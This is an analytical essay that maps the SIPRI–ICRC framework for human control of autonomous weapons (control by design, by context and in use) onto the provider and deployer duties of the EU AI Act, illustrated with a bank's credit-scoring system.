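# Control by design, by context and in use: a weapons-control framework applied to provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

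## Why compare weapons control with the EU AI Act

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, excludes purely military systems. But weapons control and the Act share the problem of how to keep people in control of a system when nobody approves each action it takes.

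In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published jointly with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) concluded that control needs a combination of limits on the weapon, control of the environment it works in, and human supervision while it runs. The EU AI Act instead divides duties by party, with one set for the provider, which makes a system, and another for the deployer, which uses it. Comparing the three kinds of control with these duties is a way to find out whether the Act leaves any of them unassigned.

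### What the user of an autonomous weapon does not know

Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, a soldier who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the target or the time and place of the resulting force. When SIPRI (2020) released the report, its researcher Vincent Boulanin said the main concern was that "the user does not know or choose the specific target".

This follows from how such weapons work. The weapon's software compares sensor data with a target profile, a set of technical indicators programmed in advance, and a match triggers the attack. So people make their decisions when they program the weapon and when they activate it, and the force comes later, when the situation may have changed. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that enemy forces are using. It is a lawful target only while they are in it. Civilians may also move in next door before the attack. The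 laws of war require the people who plan and carry out an attack to judge such things in the circumstances of the moment, but here they have to judge before they know those circumstances.

Even a weapon that follows fixed rules, such as "if x happens, do y", is hard to predict, because the consequences of doing y depend on who is nearby. (Weapons that keep learning after activation are even harder to predict, and some critics call them unpredictable by design.) For the same reason, Boulanin and colleagues count an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, not when its sensors detect something. From activation on, everyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the weapon has detected them yet.

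Something similar happens when a bank uses a credit-scoring system. The head of lending approves the system in January. In June it scores an applicant whom the head of lending has never heard of, in an economy that may have changed since the approval. The head of lending approved a whole class of future scores, and every future applicant was exposed to them from the day the bank switched the system on.

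The likeness has limits, because an autonomous weapon is the extreme case. By definition, nobody intervenes between its choice of target and its attack, whereas a loan officer may look at a score before anyone decides, and the bank can reconsider a refused loan. But a loan officer with several hundred scores to get through in a day may not be much more of a check. Article 14 of the Act addresses this danger by requiring that the system be provided to its user in a form that helps the people overseeing it stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

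### The AI Act, by way of a bank loan

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems. Most of the Act's duties concern these systems, and they are the only ones relevant to this comparison.

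An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass a third-party safety assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is if it falls within an area of use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring or biometric identification. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" or to set their credit score, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that banks have paid close attention to it.

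A system listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk classification if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't apply to any system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation, so a credit-scoring system is unlikely to qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover harder cases. They appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline in the Act.

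Suppose a software company builds a credit-scoring system and sells it to a bank. Except where noted, the definitions below come from the Act's amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

- The software company is the **provider**: whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Hiring contractors to write the code does not change this.
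- The bank is the **deployer**: an organisation or person using an AI system under its authority, other than for personal non-professional purposes.
- The loan officers whom the bank puts in charge of watching the scores are the **overseers**. The Act has no noun for them, only the phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".
- The loan applicant is an **affected person**. The Act uses this term and never defines it, although its list of definitions runs to 68 numbered points. A workable meaning is someone about whom the system produces an output or whom its use can harm. That takes in the applicant's partner, who was going to live in the house as well.

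An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds its own scoring system and runs it under its own name.

Two more terms link the software company to the bank. The **intended purpose** of a system is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use stated in its documents. The **instructions for use** are the information the provider gives the deployer about that purpose and about proper use. Suppose the instructions describe a tool for scoring salaried applicants for consumer loans of up to €50,000. The company will have tested the tool on those applicants and loans, and its accuracy figures apply to them. If the bank then uses the tool to score self-employed mortgage applicants, it is using the tool outside its intended purpose and has probably also broken its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions.

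Sales material also counts towards the intended purpose, so a brochure that promises good results on mortgages can widen it. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes use on mortgages if banks would predictably try it. Still, the provider defines the intended purpose through the documents it writes, and many of the other duties, both its own and the bank's, start from that definition.

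### When the duties apply

As of early December 2026 the high-risk duties do not apply to anyone. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Commission proposed this amending law in November 2025, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The dates are now:

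- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, such as the bank's;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I.

The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives both dates. According to the timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. No further delay has been adopted, but one would not be surprising.

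For many deployers, the transitional rule in Article 111(2) matters more than the date the Act's high-risk duties start to apply. If a provider put a system on the market before that date, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The explanatory recitals to the Omnibus add that later units of the same type and model are treated the same way if the first unit was on the market in time. On a plain reading, a bank could buy a 2026 model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, as long as the provider had not significantly changed the design. Data protection and banking law would still apply. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

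The duties for Annex I systems are also less settled than those for Annex III systems, which makes them less suitable for a comparison. The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and left most of the detail to machinery law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify for which other products the Act's requirements do not apply because product law already protects people at least as well.

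Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act still regulates too much, but someone who worries that it regulates too little could accept much of the description, since the wording of Article 14 on human oversight and of the deployer's main duties in Article 26 did not change. However, "cosmetic" goes too far, because the changes weakened a duty that affects human oversight. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as best they could, that their staff, including those who oversee AI systems, knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge, with no particular level to reach.

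### Weapons stay outside the Act

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. The exclusion was deliberate, as Recital 24 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

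The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Finabel (2026), a body that works on cooperation between European armies, reads the Act as covering dual-use AI, meaning systems with both military and civilian uses. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius objects that the Act does not explicitly address such systems. They can both be right, because no article is devoted to dual use, but the exclusion applies only "in so far as" the purpose is military. Face-matching software that guards an army base would therefore come under the Act once a hospital installed it at the entrance. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to police use that overlaps with national security.

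Because of the exclusion, the weapons framework cannot be used to interpret the Act. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. A judge deciding what "effectively" requires would look to the Act's wording and purpose and to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A report on weapons has no legal authority on that question. Having every control on the SIPRI–ICRC list therefore does not guarantee that a bank complies with the Act, and lacking one is not in itself a breach.

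The framework offers a way to test the Act's coverage. Duties missing from the Act are hard to notice without a separate list to compare it with. The SIPRI–ICRC list suits this purpose because Boulanin and colleagues started from what control requires and had no stake in how the EU would divide the work between companies. They also stress that their three kinds of measure are not tied to specific technologies, though they had future weapons in mind rather than civilian uses such as lending.

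The comparison borrows from weapons control only the list of what someone has to control. How much control is enough remains a question for EU law. The laws of war would be a strange source for that standard, and an unacceptable one in a civilian setting such as a bank, because they permit an attack that will kill civilians, provided the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

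### The question, and who would want the answer

If control needs limits on the system, on its surroundings and on its operation, does the Act make someone responsible for each?

An army can exercise control by design, by context and in use within one chain of command, but in the loan case these are divided among a software company, a bank and a loan officer. The software company can build limits into the system but never sees the bank's customers. The bank decides which customers to score but cannot look inside the model, and the loan officer works through a queue of applications on a screen. Each may reasonably assume that another has dealt with a given risk. The Act's wording also gives some reason to suspect that risks could be missed, because Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, and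 someone else must handle the rest.

The bank's compliance officer probably has the most immediate use for an answer, with about a year left and a contract to negotiate. It would help the officer to know which controls come with the product and which the bank has to organise itself. An auditor could use the same mapping to check who holds each control and what evidence there is. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, needs to know whether to pursue a complaint about refused loans with the software company or the bank.

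Where the mapping shows a gap that no party's duty covers, the gap is a matter for legislators, because a bank cannot breach a duty that does not exist. The mapping is also relevant to the officials who draft guidance. The Omnibus added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Guidelines can make a vague duty more specific, but they cannot create a new one.

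## The SIPRI–ICRC framework: three kinds of control across three phases

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By 2019 they broadly agreed that people must keep some form of control over these weapons. The usual phrase was "meaningful human control", and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) counted its "constructive ambiguity" among its merits. Governments could agree on the phrase without agreeing on what a commander or an operator would have to do.

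SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Participants worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. The scenarios varied in whether civilians might be nearby, how narrow the target profile was and how far the weapon relied on machine learning. No single combination of controls suited every scenario. Boulanin and colleagues drew on these discussions and on further research for the framework they published a year later. They present its conclusions as their own, not as a consensus of the workshop.

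### Why someone has to be in control

The framework rests on legal, ethical and operational reasons for control. Part of the legal problem is that circumstances change between activation and attack, but part would remain even if they did not. The rule of proportionality requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A weapon works with sensor readings and the thresholds in its target profile. A commander may use a software estimate of how many people are in a building, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, many experts agree that such a calculation is not itself the proportionality assessment and cannot replace the commander's decision.

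Some people judge the ethics of a control mainly by whether it leads to more or less harm. Others care about how the decision to use force is made. They want a person who intends the use of force, can give reasons for it and has to answer to others who contest those reasons. This concern is most acute when the target is a human being. Even if a weapon could recognise a white flag, nobody would be in a position to show mercy beyond what the law requires. Taken strictly, this view rules out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that fire only at unoccupied military objects such as incoming missiles.

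Armed forces also have operational reasons to keep human control over weapons. An unpredictable weapon endangers the troops who use it, and a strike on a target that fits the profile exactly may still be a mistake if the strategy has recently changed.

From all this Boulanin and colleagues derive a requirement with two parts:

- The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use, which takes an understanding of both the weapon and the environment.
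- The user must exercise judgement and intent in the use of force in specific attacks, which takes effective influence over how the weapon functions.

A person can meet one part without meeting the other. An operator who has a stop button but does not know what triggers the weapon has influence without certainty. A commander who knows exactly what a weapon will do, but cannot alter or stop it once it is running, has certainty with little or no influence.

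The requirement applies to each attack, and one attack can include several strikes, so it does not oblige a person to approve every shot. But it limits an attack to a size that someone can form a judgement about, because nobody can be reasonably certain what a weapon will do across a whole province over a month.

### The three kinds of control

**Control by design** covers limits and mechanisms built into the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues call it control over the weapon's parameters of use and divide it into four groups of measures.

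The most important limit is probably the one on targets. Engineers can restrict a weapon to one type of target, such as tanks or incoming munitions, and narrow its target profile by combining heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic signature or image recognition. They can also program in a no-strike list of schools and hospitals. These limits work better for a warship, which is a military objective by nature and remains one, than for a bridge, which is a lawful target only in some circumstances. A sensor registers the bridge's shape, which stays the same when those circumstances end.

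The other groups are simpler. Limits on space and time keep the weapon fixed in place, confine it to an area, or cap its "loiter time", which is how long it operates autonomously. Control over effects means, for example, that the user knows the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver. A fail-safe makes the weapon stop, self-destruct or return to a set area if it malfunctions or crosses its limits.

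**Control by context** restricts or arranges the surroundings. The user can choose a place without civilians or keep civilians out. At sea and in the air, keeping them out means declaring and enforcing an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft. On land, it means using physical barriers, warning signs and voice warnings. Armies already take such measures around air-defence systems and anti-vehicle mines.

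Nobody can supervise an anti-personnel mine, so armies relied on signs and fences. These did not protect civilians well enough, and the Ottawa Treaty banned the mines in 1997. This is the framework's clearest historical case of control by context failing. It does not test that kind of control alone, since a mine usually has no time limit either and goes off under anyone who steps on it, but it does show what happens when a fence has to make up for the lack of other controls.

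**Control in use** is human supervision of the weapon while it operates, with the power to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues call it control through human–machine interaction. The supervisor may be able to authorise or veto an attack, override the targeting, abort the task or switch the weapon off. This requires a communication link, an interface that gives an adequate picture of the situation, and enough time. The delay between a supervisor's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a veto that takes minutes to reach the weapon may be of little use.

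A person can be involved in the choice of target to different degrees. Boulanin and colleagues adapt a four-step scale from Daniele Amoroso and others:

1. A person deliberates about the target before every use of force.
2. The weapon system offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
3. The weapon system selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The weapon selects and attacks, and a person can only veto or cancel.

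Formally, only a weapon at step 4 is autonomous. But if the person at step 2 or 3 approves whatever the software proposes without assessing it, Boulanin and colleagues would regard the weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Similarly, a credit-scoring system is in effect autonomous if an overworked loan officer clicks "approve" on every score.

Supervision also takes staff. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, researchers on human–robot interaction, for the number of people who should be responsible for a group of robotic vehicles:

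humans = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is whatever a vehicle carries, such as a camera or a missile. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, with one for each drone, one for each payload and one safety officer. A smaller team may miss errors, while a larger one coordinates less well and exposes people to danger unnecessarily.

Twenty-one people for ten drones is a lot, and armies are interested in autonomy partly to reduce such numbers. The ICRC (2021) lists among the supposed military benefits of autonomous weapons that they can operate in swarms with fewer people than remote-controlled ones need. Applying the formula literally would remove most of that benefit. It is better to treat it as a rule of thumb, since it leaves out how long the watch lasts and how difficult it is. The formula has no obvious counterpart in lending, where there are no vehicles to count, but the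 reasoning behind it carries over more easily. One person cannot watch the targets, the surroundings and the state of the machine at once, so each needs someone with a clear role. Research on how well people supervise machines gives further reasons not to rely on a lone supervisor.

### Kinds of control and phases of control

The names "control by design" and "control in use" can mislead, because design and use are also phases in the life of a system, and neither kind of control happens entirely during the phase that shares its name.

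A time limit is a single control that spans all three phases, and it belongs to one kind because it limits the system itself. Engineers build a timer into the weapon, a commander planning the mission sets it to twenty minutes at deployment, and the weapon shuts down when the timer runs out during use. A stop button serves control in use because its purpose is to let a supervisor intervene, even though engineers have to install it long before anyone activates the weapon.

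The bank's scoring tool could have a similar limit. The software company adds a setting for the maximum loan, the bank sets it to €50,000, and the tool does not score anything larger.

Boulanin and colleagues cross the kinds with the phases in a figure that has six entries for nine possible combinations. Going by the wording of the entries, they fit together like this:

| Kind of control | Design phase | Deployment phase | Use phase |
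|---|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** (weapon parameters) | Limit target type and profile; make it possible to control area and duration; ensure fail-safes | Set the limits on area and duration, on targets and on the application of force | No entry |
| **Control by context** (environment) | No entry | No entry | Maintain an understanding of the surroundings; exclude protected people and objects; enforce exclusion zones, barriers and warnings |
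| **Control in use** (human–machine interaction) | Ensure a mechanism for supervision, intervention and deactivation; train users | Set the parameters for supervision, intervention and deactivation | Maintain supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate |

It would be a mistake to read the three blanks as combinations where nobody can do anything. The time limit is still at work in the use phase, and Boulanin and colleagues themselves mention users who move a weapon by remote control to keep it in its area. Somebody has to choose the location and put up the barriers before activation, so control by context must begin at deployment at the latest. (The entry on exclusion zones may be meant to cover that phase too.)

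The blank for control by context in the design phase matters most for a comparison with the AI Act. Designers do not control the battlefield, but Boulanin and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that designers must anticipate where and how the weapon will operate. The provider of a high-risk AI system does something similar when it writes down the system's intended purpose.

Control by design and control by context also overlap, as Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge. They list limits on time and space under both headings. We can sort such cases by what the measure acts on. A built-in virtual boundary that the weapon cannot cross is control by design, while a commander's decision to use the weapon only in an empty stretch of desert is control by context, even though the result on the ground may be the same.

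Other writers divide control by phase alone. An article in Just Security, for example, distinguishes the decisions of designers, commanders and operators. This helps identify who acts when, but it is less useful for identifying what is missing, because all three could focus on the weapon while nobody considers the civilians around it.

The phases also differ in importance. In 2018 the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons set out a sequence that runs from early studies through development, acquisition, deployment and use to a review afterwards. Boulanin and colleagues object to treating this as a linear series of equal steps. They start from what a person needs to be able to do in a specific attack and work backwards to what engineers must build and testers must check, including in the legal review that states carry out before they adopt a new weapon. Asaro proposed a similar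 order in a 2019 statement to the UN talks, starting with what the operator must do, or "control by use", and then turning to weapon design.

### How the kinds combine

An army will normally need all three kinds of control at once. Boulanin and colleagues require the combination in "all foreseeable scenarios" in one place, but only in "most foreseeable circumstances" in another. One of their own cases is also an exception, so "normally" seems a fair reading.

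The mix of controls varies with the weapon, the environment and the user. Where one kind of control is inadequate or hard to apply, the SIPRI–ICRC paper says the others "may rise in prominence". Its wording is stronger for particular situations, where other controls "need" to compensate for the weak one. Anything weaker would be hard to defend given the paper's two-part requirement, because a user who loses one source of certainty about a weapon's effects and adds nothing in its place is left less certain of those effects.

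Control by design can make up for a loss of control in use, but only if it is in place beforehand, as the SIPRI–ICRC example of a jammed communication link shows. Suppose a weapon flies towards its target area while a supervisor watches through a data link. Without an adversary, the supervisor could relax a little during the approach and concentrate once the weapon is armed and searching. But an enemy can jam the link, and then nobody can veto an attack. The planners have to assume that this will happen, so they restrict the weapon in advance to a type of target that is safe to attack without supervision, and they give it a fail-safe that triggers without an outside signal.

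Speed can weaken human supervision, as jamming does. A ship attacked by many missiles has to respond faster than a person can assess each one, so the limits on the weapon and on its surroundings have to be stricter. In a town, control by context is weak because it is hard to keep civilians out of the place where they live, so target limits have to be stricter and supervision closer.

This kind of trading is more limited for weapons that target people than for weapons that target objects. Whether a person is a lawful target can change from one moment to the next, as when a soldier surrenders or a civilian picks up a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that any limits on the system and its surroundings could deal with that, so they expect weapons that target people to need more human involvement in all circumstances, possibly to the point where a person controls them remotely and they are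 no longer autonomous. For weapons that target objects, they allow an exception to the rule that all three kinds of control are needed. Supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances if the other two kinds of control give enough certainty that no protected person or object is at risk.

High-risk AI systems in Annex III of the AI Act mostly produce outputs about people, and profiles often miss relevant facts about a person. This is some reason to compare these systems with the anti-personnel case more than with the anti-materiel one, although they do not kill anyone and an applicant's income changes more slowly than a soldier's intention to surrender.

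In some situations, no kind of control may be able to make up for weakness in the others. A complex weapon that roams a large, populated area for days would be hard to limit and supervise, and nobody could clear its surroundings. Under the two-part requirement, an army should not use it there. The ICRC had already raised serious doubts about whether autonomous weapons could be used lawfully over large areas or for long periods.

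### What one control cannot replace

Shifting weight from one kind of control to another is allowed, within limits. Boulanin and colleagues rule out two substitutions.

First, human involvement at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use. A legal adviser may have approved the weapon, engineers may have tested it for years, and a general may have signed the rules for its use, but none of them knew the circumstances of the particular attack. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, makes the same distinction and adds that designers may have to make weapons work at human speed, because a person cannot control a weapon at the point of use if it acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

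This is compatible with the anti-materiel weapon that nobody supervises if "point of use" includes the decision to activate. A commander who switches on a ship's missile defence for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea knows the circumstances and can judge them. Someone has therefore made a judgement about this attack, even though nobody watches each interception. The commander could not make that judgement in advance for every attack in the coming year.

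Second, controlling the environment does not relieve the user of the duty to judge. After fencing off an area, a commander still has to decide whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and what further precautions are feasible. The fence makes these judgements easier and more reliable, but it does not justify skipping them, because fences are imperfect and the law puts the duty on the people who plan and carry out the attack. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that limits built into the weapon at best support a person's judgement.

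Both limits are relevant to how the AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. If the reasoning about weapons holds for lending, a software company's careful testing at an earlier stage cannot replace a judgement by someone at the bank who knows what is happening when the bank uses the scores. Whether the Act requires such a judgement, and from whom, is a separate question.

### Would better technology need less control?

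The experts at the Stockholm workshop fell into two broad camps. One expects technology to solve the problem, because engineers could one day build weapons that distinguish targets and respond to context well enough to comply with the law. On this view, the more sophisticated the weapon, the more tasks an army can give it and the less control the user needs during the attack. A user who had lawfully chosen to use the weapon would need only to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians.

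The other camp holds that the law addresses people and requires those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make value judgements in context. On this view, people may use autonomous weapons, but only under controls strict enough to leave them able to make those judgements, however good the technology gets.

Boulanin and colleagues report that both camps accept the three kinds of control as a minimum in practice. This agreement may be temporary, because the technology camp thinks the controls compensate for present shortcomings and can be relaxed as those disappear. Some of the shortcomings described in 2020 have already disappeared. To illustrate the limits of computer vision, the report includes a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank on a colleague, with the comment that software could not grasp why people in the picture are smiling. Current AI models explain such pictures without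 much trouble.

Progress of this sort strengthens the technology camp's case on recognition. It helps less with predictability, since machine-learning systems are often harder to interpret than older rule-based ones. It does not affect the other camp's main argument, which never depended on machines being bad at their task.

The ICRC has another reply to the claim that autonomous weapons would comply with the law better than people do. It argues that people use weapons in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their specific targets and people who do not. Any difficulty people have today in foreseeing the effects of an attack, the ICRC argues, will be greater if they do not know what they are attacking. This is persuasive for a weapon that roams widely, but less so for a missile-defence system, where the only realistic alternative may be a person who reacts too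 late.

Both camps accept the list of controls, so the comparison with the AI Act does not depend on which is right. The dispute would matter if someone argued that a sufficiently accurate scoring system needs no overseer, an argument that would resemble the technology camp's reasoning.

### From the framework to the treaty talks

Boulanin and colleagues left open, as the ICRC had, whether states should turn the three kinds of control into binding rules, standards or best practice. In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding law, citing the joint report among its sources.

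It recommended two prohibitions. One covers autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. For the rest it recommended four kinds of limit:

- on the types of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature;
- on duration, geographical scope and scale of use;
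- on situations of use, for instance only where there are no civilians;
- on human–machine interaction, to ensure supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

Limits on targets belong to control by design, limits on situations to control by context, and supervision to control in use. Limits on duration and area can fall under design or context, as before. The prohibitions are a larger change, because the 2020 framework is meant for working out which combination of controls is sufficient, and the ICRC now holds that no combination is sufficient for some weapons. The AI Act's banned practices are comparable to these prohibitions.

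The framework also reached the UN's group of experts. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds a similar classification in the chair's summary of the group's 2020 discussions. According to the summary, states must ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on tasks, target profiles, time-frame, movement and operating environment. By 2022, Puscas wrote, the three kinds of control were widely considered practical limits on autonomous weapons. However, the chair's summary is not binding, and it is much easier to agree on a classification than on a rule.

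Military use of autonomous weapons was meanwhile becoming less constrained. In 2021 the ICRC described existing use as tightly limited: mostly against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under real-time supervision. By March 2026 the ICRC (2026) was warning of a trend towards looser constraints on where armies may use these weapons and against what. Control by context and control by design are supposed to supply those constraints.

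In September 2026 the group of experts adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down. Løvold favours a treaty and criticises the process, but gives a detailed account of what followed. In November the CCW's member states met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, where a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Overnight on the last day, "instrument" replaced "protocol" in the draft text, and Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which were gone by 3:30 a.m.

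On 21 November the states adopted a mandate for the group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it is binding only after it has been drafted. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

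Løvold concludes that states that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. That may be too pessimistic about the next two years, since the mandate does not exclude a binding protocol. But any party can still block one in 2028, as in 2026.

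## Deciding which party holds each control

The SIPRI–ICRC framework sorts controls by kind and phase, and the AI Act sorts duties by party. Mapping one onto the other means determining, for each combination of kind and phase, whether the Act makes the provider, the deployer, both or no one responsible.

The provider usually holds the controls in the design phase, and the deployer holds those in the use phase. For example, a software company designs a credit-scoring tool and a bank uses it. This division leaves out the deployment phase, when the bank configures the tool and decides whom to score. It also has exceptions, because the provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, including long after the sale, and a deployer that changes a system enough takes over the provider's duties.

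AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little human involvement, make the line even harder to draw. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each reply, she would gain nothing from the agent, and a later review of overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what she cares about. Baum and colleagues propose that she set rules, values and conditions for handing a matter back to her before the agent starts, and refine them after inspecting what it did. In the weapons framework such limits are control by design, because they restrict the system itself, yet here the user sets them. Baum and colleagues count this as human oversight, arguably of the sort Article 14 requires.

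The think tank CERRE (2025) likewise argues that agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal scholars already see such systems straining the Act's fixed roles. A reasonable first guess is that the provider holds design controls and the deployer holds use controls, but this should be checked against the articles for each control.

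### Translating the terms

The closest counterpart of an attack is an individual decision, such as the refusal of one loan. That is where the harm reaches a person. But for Boulanin and colleagues an attack starts at activation and can include several strikes. By that measure a refused loan corresponds to a strike, and the attack is everything the tool scores between the day the bank switches it on and the day the bank switches it off. (Some lawyers instead hold that an attack starts whenever the weapon detects or selects a target, which would make each score an attack of its own.)

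The weapons framework limits an attack to a size that someone can judge. A bank's scoring tool, however, may run for years, and Article 26 does not require the bank to stop periodically and decide whether to continue. So it is safest to treat each individual decision as the unit of harm, and to ask separately who decides how long the tool runs.

The weapon user corresponds to either the deployer or the overseer. Boulanin and colleagues use "user" for the person or group that plans, decides on or carries out an attack. At the bank, the head of lending plans and decides, and loan officers do the rest. The laws of war bind weapon users themselves, whereas Article 26 binds the deployer, which is usually an organisation. If a loan officer ignores an obviously faulty score, the bank answers to the authorities and the officer answers to the bank. The overseer also doesn't have to be the person who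 decides, since one officer may watch the scoring for faults while a colleague signs the refusals.

A target profile and an intended purpose both specify what a system is for, but a target profile is part of the software, whereas an intended purpose is text. Stating that the tool is for salaried applicants does not stop it from scoring a self-employed one unless the company also builds in a check. The closer technical counterpart of a target profile is the data the tool uses, the weight it gives them and the cut-off below which the bank refuses a loan. The bank may well choose the cut-off, so both parties may shape this counterpart, even though the provider alone defines the intended purpose. An intended purpose is also broader than a target profile because it includes the context and conditions of use, which belong to control by context.

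Civilians and affected persons are the worst match of the four. Nobody may target a civilian, but most affected persons are the people the system is meant to assess. A loan applicant is in the position of the target, and only the applicant's partner resembles a bystander. An army can keep civilians out of an area, but a bank cannot keep applicants away from a tool meant to score them, though it can choose which of them to score by machine. Nor does any affected person correspond to a combatant, whom an army may lawfully attack, because the Act is meant to protect the fundamental rights of every affected person. Control by context in a bank therefore has to mean something other than keeping people away from the system.

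### Both types of oversight measure start with the provider

The Commission publishes the amended Act online, article by article. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. They come in two types, and a system may have either or both:

- measures that the provider identifies and, where technically feasible, builds into the system;
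- measures that the provider identifies as appropriate for the deployer to carry out.

An on-screen warning that an applicant's data are incomplete would be built into the scoring tool. The bank would carry out a rule that a second loan officer reviews every refusal within 20 points of the cut-off.

The provider has to identify both types of measure before it puts the system on the market, even though the deployer carries out the second type. The software company therefore decides that the bank should supply a second loan officer, and it has to do this without having seen how busy the bank's branches are. The bank can add measures of its own, and probably should, but Article 14(3) does not require it to identify any.

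Article 14(3) does not rank the two types of measure, but other provisions limit how far a provider can rely on written instructions instead of built-in controls. Article 14(4) lists abilities that the system must give its overseers, such as interpreting and reversing an output, and Article 9(5) puts design ahead of information.

### From the provider's instructions to the bank's staff

The bank learns about the oversight measures from the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must describe these measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. They must also give the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider tested for, and known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. "When appropriate", they must add how the system performs for specific groups of people. The information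 must be concise and complete.

Article 26(1) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions. If the instructions call for a second review of narrow refusals and the bank skips it, the bank breaks EU law and perhaps its contract too.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. The bank can assign the second review to a branch manager or a central team, but it cannot drop the review. The Act contains no staffing formula like the one for drones, so unless the instructions give a number, the bank also decides how many reviewers to use. Article 26(2) requires it to give overseers the "necessary support", but a bank that wants to save money may decide that little support is necessary.

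### Information going back

The UN experts' sequence for weapons ends with a review to draw lessons for the future. An army can order its own units to report. A software company needs information from a bank that uses its software at least as much, because the bank finds out which borrowers repay, but the company cannot order the bank to share it.

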